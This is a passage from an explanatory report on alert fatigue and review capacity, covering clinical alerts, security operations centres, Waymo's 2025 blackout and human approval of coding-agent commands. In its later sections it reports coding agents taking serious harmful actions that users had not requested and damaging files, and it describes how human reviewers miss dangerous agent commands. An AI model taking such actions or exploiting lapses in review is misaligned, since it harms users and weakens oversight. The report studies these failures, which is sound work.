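Alerts that each pass their own test can together become too many to read. The clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied used between 93 and 98 kinds of reminder in any year, and the typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Each kind therefore appeared, on average, in only about one visit in 30.

Suppose the clinics test one more reminder of this sort. If the 30% relationship is causal, acceptance of all the other reminders will fall by about 1%, say from 20% to 19.8%, which hardly any trial could detect. But 30 of them would add one reminder to every visit, and acceptance of the rest would fall from 20% to 14%. Researchers could test each of the 30 in its own trial and correctly conclude that it was helpful and caused no noticeable burden.

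An ordinary trial of a new alert isn't designed to detect whether it makes doctors pay less attention to other alerts. One group of doctors sees the new alert and the other doesn't, while both still see all the old ones. The researchers then compare how often each group does what the new alert recommends. That comparison doesn't measure whether doctors in the first group pay slightly less attention to an unrelated allergy warning.

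Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians, of which 96 tested alerts. Only 14 of the alert trials measured alert fatigue in any way, including by a survey question. Of all 106 trials, only six mentioned whether the site had other such tools, and only three reported any continuing check on the software's performance.

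Of the 106 trials, 65 reported a positive main result. These results may not be due to the alerts alone, since 47 trials combined the software with something else, such as staff training or regular feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that incomplete reporting of such details makes it hard to tell whether a result will hold elsewhere.

Family doctors face the same accumulation of alerts. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues point out in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) that the case for adding reminders rests on evidence about one condition at a time, while few researchers have studied their combined effect on a single doctor. The doctors in the nine studies they reviewed valued reminders as a safety net, but complained that there were too many and that the interruptions could put patients at risk.

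AI products can have this problem as they add filters. Suppose the chatbot company starts with its self-harm filter and later adds nine more, for fraud, threats, child safety and so on. If each filter flags 1% of harmless conversations and their mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 10%. If the same staff read all the flags, the self-harm team's results may get worse even though the team hasn't changed anything.

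To keep new filters from making reviewers less responsive to existing flags, the company could limit the number of flags per reviewer, so that a team that wants to add a filter has to cut flags elsewhere. It could also introduce new filters to some groups of reviewers before others and compare how well each group responds to the existing flags. This comparison needs many more cases of real danger than a pilot provides, because the effect of any single filter may be tiny.

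### Retiring weak alerts and suppressing repeats

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that help nobody. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of a children's hospital that removed irrelevant alerts about drug combinations, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%.

That drop doesn't show that the pharmacists paid more attention. Suppose they receive 100 alerts and override 93. If the hospital removes 50 alerts that they would have overridden, they override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and still act on the same seven. To show that retiring alerts reduces fatigue, the hospital would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change. But even if those responses stay the same, halving the number of interruptions saves staff time.

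Users can help identify alerts to remove. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that asked doctors about 35 kinds of alert. The ones they found most troublesome included a notice that pharmacists had stopped checking prescriptions for the day and a warning that the hospital would receive less money for prescriptions with seven or more drugs. The hospital removed two kinds that it considered unimportant for patient safety. Dislike alone is a poor reason to remove an alert, since the kidney alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed might also have been unpopular.

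Some weak alerts need to be repaired rather than deleted. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant to help nurses arrange suicide assessments. It went off because of an old diagnosis, such as depression, on the patient's problem list rather than the reason for the current admission, and it gave the nurse no way to act. Deleting it would stop the interruptions, but staff would still need another way to notice patients at risk of suicide.

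Hospitals could also show an alert once instead of repeating it. In Ancker and colleagues' data, repeats for the same patient within a year made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats, so suppressing those repeats would have lost about one accepted alert for every 1,000 suppressed. Repeats are more useful for reminders of recommended care, since a patient who declines a vaccine in October may accept it in December. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders after an initial override, so about one in eight still led to action.

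For an AI filter, a repeat alert might be a second flag on the same conversation. The company could add the new message to the existing flag, so the reviewer sees one case instead of several. It should still alert the reviewer again if the danger seems to have increased.

### Ranking alerts and sending them to someone else

Another approach is to rank alerts by danger so that only the worst interrupt people. A 3,200-bed hospital in China did this after two years of too many irrelevant alerts. *Development and Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital's pharmacists sorted the rules into grades. The software blocked orders in the highest grade. For lower grades, it showed a warning that the doctor could override, and pharmacists reviewed the flagged prescriptions afterwards.

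Alerts fell from 2.52% of medication orders to 2.30% in the following year, but their number rose slightly, from 130,286 to 133,562, because the hospital issued more orders. Alerts about drugs that shouldn't be combined in one preparation fell by more than half, while alerts about kidney function more than doubled. Pharmacists intervened for about 2.2% of patients in both years.

This is weak evidence for ranking. The hospital opened its prescription review centre when it began using the revised rules, so Lin and colleagues can't separate the two effects. They also counted alerts and interventions rather than overrides. The new alerts may still have been more useful than the old ones, but the totals can't show this.

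Blocking the most dangerous orders has its own risks. The 2025 review of 69 studies includes a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a blood thinner and a certain antibiotic together. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others stopped the blood thinner by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. A strict block suits cases where almost every alert is right or where someone can quickly authorise an exception.

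Sending alerts to another profession could help if those people have more time or are more willing to follow the advice. At the New York clinics, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more often than doctors did, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%, and the alerts were not randomly assigned. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have followed the advice more often because they had less training in pharmacology. If so, higher acceptance might not mean better decisions.

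The 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes a programme led by nursing informatics staff that reduced interruptions for nurses by finding alerts to retire or redesign. It also recommends matching alerts to each person's role and tracking how many alerts each role receives. Without that tracking, a hospital might reduce alerts for doctors by overloading pharmacists and count the change as a success.

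On current evidence, retiring useless alerts and suppressing repeated drug alerts seem the safest places to start, because they save time even if fatigue is not the problem. Ranking and rerouting alerts depend more on local details. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that single-site studies have shown ranked alerts, required justifications and automatic suppression to be feasible, but feasibility at one hospital is weak evidence that patients elsewhere would be safer.

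A company can limit the risk of removing an alert by letting it run silently for a while, as four health systems did with the old sepsis model. The alert still records the cases it would have flagged, but notifies nobody. Staff then read a sample of those cases and check whether another safeguard caught the dangerous ones. If the alert has a precision of 2%, they would have to read about 500 silent flags to find ten real dangers. If no other safeguard had noticed the person in one of those ten cases, the company would have a reason to bring the alert back.

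## Sizing review teams for volume and sudden surges

After a company retires its weak alerts, reviewers still have to read the rest soon enough to help. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation the next morning may be too late for someone who was in danger the night before. How long a flag waits depends on how close the reviewers are to capacity and whether flags arrive steadily or all at once.

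### How waiting grows with load

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 12 cases an hour, or 120 between them. Cases arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes varies widely around an average of five minutes. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait before a reviewer opens a case is

average wait = C ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in cases per hour, and C is the chance that a new case finds all ten reviewers busy.

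| Load | Arrivals an hour | Chance that all ten are busy | Spare capacity an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 41% | 24 | 1 minute |
| 90% | 108 | 67% | 12 | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 83% | 6 | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 119 | 96% | about 1 | 48 minutes |
| 125% | 150 | 100% | none | grows all day |

When load rises from 80% to 95%, arrivals increase by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes eight times as long. This is because the chance of finding every reviewer busy doubles, and the spare capacity that clears the queue falls by three quarters. At 125% load, the queue keeps growing by 30 cases an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 240 cases are waiting and a new one will wait two hours.

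Delays start well below full capacity because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If no cases arrive for ten minutes and then several arrive at once, some still have to wait. The busier the team, the more likely another group arrives before reviewers have cleared the last one.

This is easy to miss in a pilot. In the invented chatbot's pilot, one person needs under nine hours of a 35-hour week to read the flags, a load of about 25%. Flags wait less than two minutes during working hours. With three times as many users, the average wait would be about 14 minutes. With four times as many, the load would be 99%, and the average wait would eventually settle at more than a working day.

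Cases wait less time when the team is larger, even at the same load. A hundred reviewers at 95% load would keep a case waiting about half a minute on average, compared with eight minutes for ten reviewers, because someone is more likely to be finishing a case at any given moment. The company loses this advantage if it splits the hundred reviewers into ten separate teams, say by language, that can't take one another's cases.

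### When many cases have the same cause

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. At an average of 96 an hour, independent arrivals would exceed 130 in fewer than one of every 1,000 hours. But a single software bug, news story or power cut can cause hundreds of requests.

Suppose that such an event adds 300 cases within a few minutes once a week, and that the ten reviewers otherwise work round the clock at 80% load. The weekly total rises by less than 2%, so the average load stays under 82%. But the team can clear only 24 extra cases an hour, so it needs more than 12 hours to catch up. A case that arrives just after the surge waits two and a half hours.

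Growth can make this worse. When cases arrive independently, their number varies proportionally less as volume grows, so managers can run a large team closer to its limit without a long ordinary queue. But a surge with a shared cause grows with the number of users. If a surge equals three hours of a team's normal arrivals, ten reviewers at 80% load take 12 hours to clear it, while a hundred reviewers at 95% load take 57 hours, even though the larger team's cases wait half as long on an ordinary day.

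Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests come in batches. One car's request might create many tasks at once, because different people judge different simulations of what could happen next. In their model, the backlog jumps with each batch and then drains. They set staffing by the chance that demand exceeds capacity rather than by average demand, and conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. An operator who plans this way still has to guess the size of the largest possible batch.

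### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases, a car would first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

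In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were out from noon, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day outside the areas still without power.

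The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. The count overstates the number of stops caused by slow confirmations because it includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams. It also counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. But its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

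The consequences extended to emergency services. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials described at least three Waymo cars that had hindered responders, according to SFCTA. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services also backed up. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A Waymo representative conceded that the company had not performed well on this.

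Average demand would have given little warning. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first detailed account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute over 11 hours. If every crossing had needed a confirmation and each confirmation had taken 30 seconds, five or six people could have handled the average load. The 30 seconds is a guess, but even at three minutes each, 32 people would have been enough.

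Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff were working that night. By February 2026, it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for about 43 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once.

The delays may also have caused further delays. A car waiting for help at a junction can block the cars behind it, which may then need help too. The simple queue doesn't account for this. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. A first-come, first-served queue may reach a car last even if it is blocking five others.

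### What Waymo changed and what critics want

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation check out of caution during its early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. The check later failed at a larger scale. The smaller outages had shown that remote staff could answer correctly, but not that they could answer hundreds of cars at once. The company was now adjusting the check to the size of its fleet.

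After the outage, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can intervene sooner. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Because staff then check fewer crossings, this second change is safe only if the software is right in the cases it used to refer to them. Waymo also told the city that it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun to prioritise operational problems by urgency.

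In January 2026, Waymo declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. It published data on the stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Waymo also opposes a fixed response time for customer support, which is a separate service for passengers, arguing that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and cars become able to handle more problems without help. It proposes that companies instead use their safety plans to describe the response times they expect.

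According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want additional permit requirements for robotaxi companies whose fleets pass a certain size. The companies would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman wants proof that they could cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wants backup remote staff for catastrophes.

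A size threshold makes sense for this problem, since a company with 20 cars could send a person to each one. But fleet size is only a proxy. A regulator who wanted to test the queue directly would ask how many requests a citywide failure could produce in ten minutes and how long the last car would wait. Outsiders can't yet work this out. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven driverless vehicle companies answered written questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Markey's office says he is preparing a law on the use of remote operators.

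### What security analysts do with an alert

Robotaxi companies rarely face such surges. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, often get more alerts on an ordinary day than they can read.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven of these centres. Detection tools raise alerts when activity matches a rule, and another program combines related alerts into an alarm. An analyst then checks which machine is involved, what was running on it, whether the activity is continuing, and whether a planned change explains it. A written procedure often lists these steps, but the analyst also needs to know what is normal on that network.

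The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of those alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. One customer sold drop tables, a kind of furniture, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. At another centre, analysts investigated a flood of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

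Harmless activity can set off an alarm even when the detector works as designed, and reviewers still have to check it, so better detection alone won't clear the queue. Analysts need local knowledge to recognise these benign triggers, and as an organisation grows, it makes more changes that someone may forget to tell them about. Outsourced centres can also pass the work on to their customers. Analysts at these centres told Alahmadi and colleagues that they reported a great many alarms because they feared missing something.

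Experienced analysts can usually tell real alarms from false ones, but they can't always explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. If a manager turned such explanations into rules for closing alerts automatically, many of the rules would rest on the wrong reason.

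### How large the backlogs are

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 44.9% of them, which left almost 13,800 a day. If all nine people had spent eight hours every day only on these alerts, each alert would have received about 19 seconds of one person's time.

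Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in that period, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and the researchers couldn't classify the rest. Leaving most of these alerts unread therefore did little harm by itself, but it is difficult to know which ones to read.

One night in November 2021, an attacker broke into a server at the centre and used it to scan other machines. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., but an analyst didn't cut the server off until 7:11, after the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. More of the attacks in the centre's records began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. A team with enough analysts for the day's total alerts can therefore still have too few at night. The number of alerts also jumped when attackers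 began scanning widely for a newly published flaw in Log4j. Yang and colleagues note that such swings make staffing hard to plan.

A slow response can cost far more than hiring enough staff. In March 2023, an employee of the British outsourcing company Capita unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device, against a target of one hour. The attacker stole data on 6.6 million people, and Capita paid a £14 million fine, according to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. The regulator found that Capita often had one analyst per shift and that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the worst of the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million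 Fine for Poor Data Security*. The security centre had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months before the attack, so Capita already had evidence that alerts were waiting too long.

### Why surveys disagree about unread alerts

Estimates of the share of security alerts that nobody investigates range from 28% to 63%. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports an average of 28% across organisations and a median of 22%, based on a survey of 250 security professionals that the firm ViB ran for Prophet Security. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reports 40% from Prophet's survey of nearly 300 people a year earlier. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026) quotes an estimate of nearly half from the institute's own survey. The 63% figure comes from the Ponemon Institute, which surveyed 649 practitioners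 in North America, according to CIO Dive. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) reports that their organisations received 4,330 alerts a day on average, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%.

The surveys covered different kinds of organisation. The median organisation in Prophet's 2026 survey received only about 100 alerts a day. The respondents probably also meant different things by "investigate". On the Ponemon figures, seven people investigating 37% of 4,330 daily alerts would each handle about 229 a day, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour day. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, the Ponemon organisations would each need about 250 people for the alerts they say they investigate.

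The method of averaging can matter as much. Suppose nine firms each receive 100 alerts a day and leave 20% unread, while a tenth receives 9,000 and leaves 70% unread. The average unread rate across the ten firms is 25%, but 65% of all alerts go unread.

Sellers of AI tools for handling alerts funded all of these reports. Prophet commissioned both of its surveys, Crogl commissioned Ponemon's, and TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper. Large backlogs help these companies sell their products. The figures may still be accurate, and the supercomputing centre's records also show far more alerts than people could read, but the answers are self-reported and nobody checked them against logs. A company would learn more from its own records of how many alerts arrived, how many its staff opened, and how long each one waited.

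Sixty percent of Prophet's 2026 respondents said an alert they had ignored later turned out to matter. Forty percent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Switching off a rule lowers the share of alerts that go unread because the rule no longer produces alerts that staff would have left unread.

### Choosing what to give up

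When more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, some will wait indefinitely unless the company changes something. This would happen if the same ten reviewers received 150 cases every hour.

**More staff.** Thirteen reviewers could handle 156 cases an hour, but the average wait would still be over eight minutes. With 15, it would be under one minute. The company pays for people who are idle about a sixth of the time, and that idle time keeps the wait short. The SANS paper calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. That leaves no idle time, so a realistic team would have to be larger. Hiring takes months, so extra staff can help with a surge that lasts an evening only if the company keeps trained people on call.

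The reviewers could sample the cases, reading a random 108 of every 150, which would hold their load at 90%. Because the choice is random, they could accurately estimate how many dangerous cases are among the unread ones, so sampling works well for measuring a safeguard. But they would leave 28% of the dangerous cases that the filter flagged unread, and would do nothing for the people in them.

Reviewers could instead read the 108 cases ranked most dangerous. If the ranking is any good, they will catch more dangerous cases than they would by choosing at random. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examines ranking in radiology, using 11,252 chest scans from before and after a Chicago hospital began using AI to move scans with suspected blood clots in the lung to the front of the queue. During working hours, the average time to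 report a scan that did show a clot fell from 69 to 47 minutes. At nights and weekends it fell by only three minutes, which could easily be chance.

The researchers' queueing model had predicted savings of 30 minutes under the heavier load and two minutes under the lighter one, because jumping a queue saves little time when the queue is short. In an earlier mathematical study, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) likewise found that ranking helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

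Ranking adds no capacity, so reading some scans sooner makes other patients wait longer. In Chicago the delay comes to a few seconds for each of the other scans, because scans with a clot were only 0.3% of everything those radiologists read. It would be much larger if the AI marked half the scans as urgent. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) offers free software for simulating several ranking tools in one queue before a hospital installs them.

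Patients are most at risk when their scans are ranked too low. The Chicago tool's reported sensitivity was about 91%, so roughly one in 11 scans with a clot stays in the ordinary queue, behind all the scans the tool has moved forward. A radiologist still reads those scans eventually, but a team at 125% load would never reach the lowest-ranked cases and would miss any dangerous ones among them. Reserving a few reviews for randomly chosen low-ranked cases would show how often that happens.

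Software can close some cases without human review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts from a recorded attack, 225 of which were real. The agents investigated each alert by searching the surrounding logs. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search as evidence of safety, although the agent may only have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

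The researchers then built a system in which one agent challenges each proposed decision and another judges between them, with stronger evidence required to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other designs, but nearly all of those were real. By its published scores, it passed on about 1% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, the supercomputing centre's analysts would have had about 150 false alarms a day to read instead of almost 13,800 alerts.

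It is doubtful that those error rates would hold there. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from two rules about web servers, and the researchers designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts. Local priorities also change, and *REFINE* (2026) identifies this as the main reason fixed instructions for such agents go out of date. The system it describes is allowed to close more alerts automatically only while it misses no high-risk alerts in a reference set. By the rule of three, a system that caught all of 225 attack alerts could still have a miss rate as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

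A company can use AI to speed up reviews while keeping a person in charge of each decision. In Prophet's survey, 57% of the teams using AI had a person review every verdict, and teams reported that AI cut investigation time by about a third on average. With the same time savings, the ten reviewers could handle 180 cases an hour, and the 150 arriving would take up 83% of their capacity. This gives up much less than closing cases automatically, as long as the reviewers still judge each case themselves rather than just approving the AI's answer.

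**Slowing intake.** The company can also reduce incoming cases by limiting new users, pausing a feature or raising the threshold for a flag. Waymo did this when it suspended rides, almost an hour after requests had begun to surge. It lost an evening's business and left people without transport. Security teams can't control how often attackers act, so their nearest equivalent is to switch off detection rules, which reduces coverage. Grouping similar alerts loses less, but at the supercomputing centre, grouped alerts about network scans left out which machines the attacker had scanned. The researchers had to recover them from connection logs that the centre keeps for only two years.

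Slowing intake is most useful when the company decides in advance when to do it. Waymo's new alert for unusual numbers of requests could serve as the trigger, provided that someone has the authority to pause the service when it goes off. For ordinary growth, the company can tie user growth to reviewer hiring. Every 1,000 users of the hypothetical chatbot add nearly nine hours of reading a week, so at 80% load, the company needs another full-time reviewer for about every 3,200 new users.

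## Testing whether reviewers still catch dangerous cases

A well-staffed team can open every flag within minutes and still dismiss some that needed action. A wrongly dismissed flag looks the same in the company's records as a correctly dismissed one, so response times can stay short while reviewers catch fewer dangerous cases. To measure how many they catch, the company needs cases whose right answer it already knows.

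### Three reasons reviewers miss things

Attention can fall as people work longer without a break. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024).

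People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Searchers tend to give up sooner and become less willing to report something ambiguous. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

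Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar gap among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with visible cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

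Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the readers knew the later session was an experiment. But no patient's treatment depended on that session, which should have made the readers less careful.

For reviewers, the relevant rate is alert precision, the share of flags that mark real dangers. If it falls from 4% in the hypothetical chatbot's pilot to below 1%, reviewers may miss a larger proportion of the real cases even if they read no more flags a day. These experiments used images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for written conversations.

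People may also stop checking a system that has behaved predictably. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and participants had to catch any that the computer missed. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine.

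After the fourth block, people with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the unchanging computer caught far fewer, and did no better with one that caught nine faults than with one that caught 14. They seem to have relied on the computer because it was consistent, even when it was inaccurate, but each of these subgroups had only six people, which is too few to be sure.

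Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Over-reliance may therefore be worst among people who check a system while doing other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, found over-reliance in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone doesn't remove it.

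A company that mistakes one of these effects for another may choose a useless remedy. For example, breaks can restore attention, but they don't change how rare dangerous cases are.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

All three effects could apply to programmers who approve a coding agent's commands. They may see hundreds of requests a day, hardly any are dangerous, and the agent has usually been right.

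Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous actually ran.

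The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, which can approve or block actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly assigned session lengths or the position of the dangerous command. If hasty testers got through more requests, they would be overrepresented late in the sessions. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands at any point and hasty ones refuse 4%. If careful testers received 80% of the early dangerous commands but only 5% of the late ones, the refusal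 rates would be about 17% and 5%, even with no change in anyone's attention.

The testers also didn't own the code. Programmers whose own data is at risk might look more closely, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have had a similar effect. The dangerous commands were obvious, whereas a real agent's mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while preparing to make it the default. Its comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, even though a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

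These objections probably don't explain the whole gap between the testers and the classifier. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's share. The evidence that people miss most dangerous commands is much stronger than the evidence that they get worse at catching them during a session.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. It reported 93% in March 2026. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests, because nearly all are harmless. Anthropic points out that users do push back on some things, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a programmer may reject a plan just because they prefer another design, so this rejection rate doesn't measure attention to danger.

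Users' settings are better evidence that many want to avoid reviewing commands at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off, so even alert users had no requests to refuse.

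Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, the manual sessions will include more dangerous work.

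In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, independent researchers Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found similar habits among 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Careful code review can't replace checking the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

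Reviewers approve some dangerous actions because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31, the request hadn't shown what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains, so even a well-rested reviewer would be no more likely to notice a dangerous one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action.

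### When growth adds to each reviewer's load

More users don't necessarily mean more work for each reviewer. Programmers who adopt a coding agent usually review their own agent's requests, so doubling the number of users also doubles the number of reviewers. Each person's load rises only if they use the agent for more hours, run several agents at once or give them longer tasks. Ten times as many programmers will still approve ten times as many dangerous commands, even if none of them is more tired.

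If a central team, such as the one that reads the chatbot's flags, hires in step with use, each reviewer's load stays steady, but each may still see fewer dangerous cases. A full-time reviewer who reads 12 flags an hour for 35 hours a week reads 420. About 16 of those are dangerous at the pilot's precision, but only about three are if prevalence falls to one in 10,000.

Reviewers' trust in the filter depends more on how long they have used it than on the number of users. A reviewer in a ten-week pilot is still getting to know the filter, while one who has used it for two years may have stopped questioning it. A growing team also has many new reviewers, who haven't had time to become complacent but know less about the job.

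### Breast-screening readers who kept their accuracy

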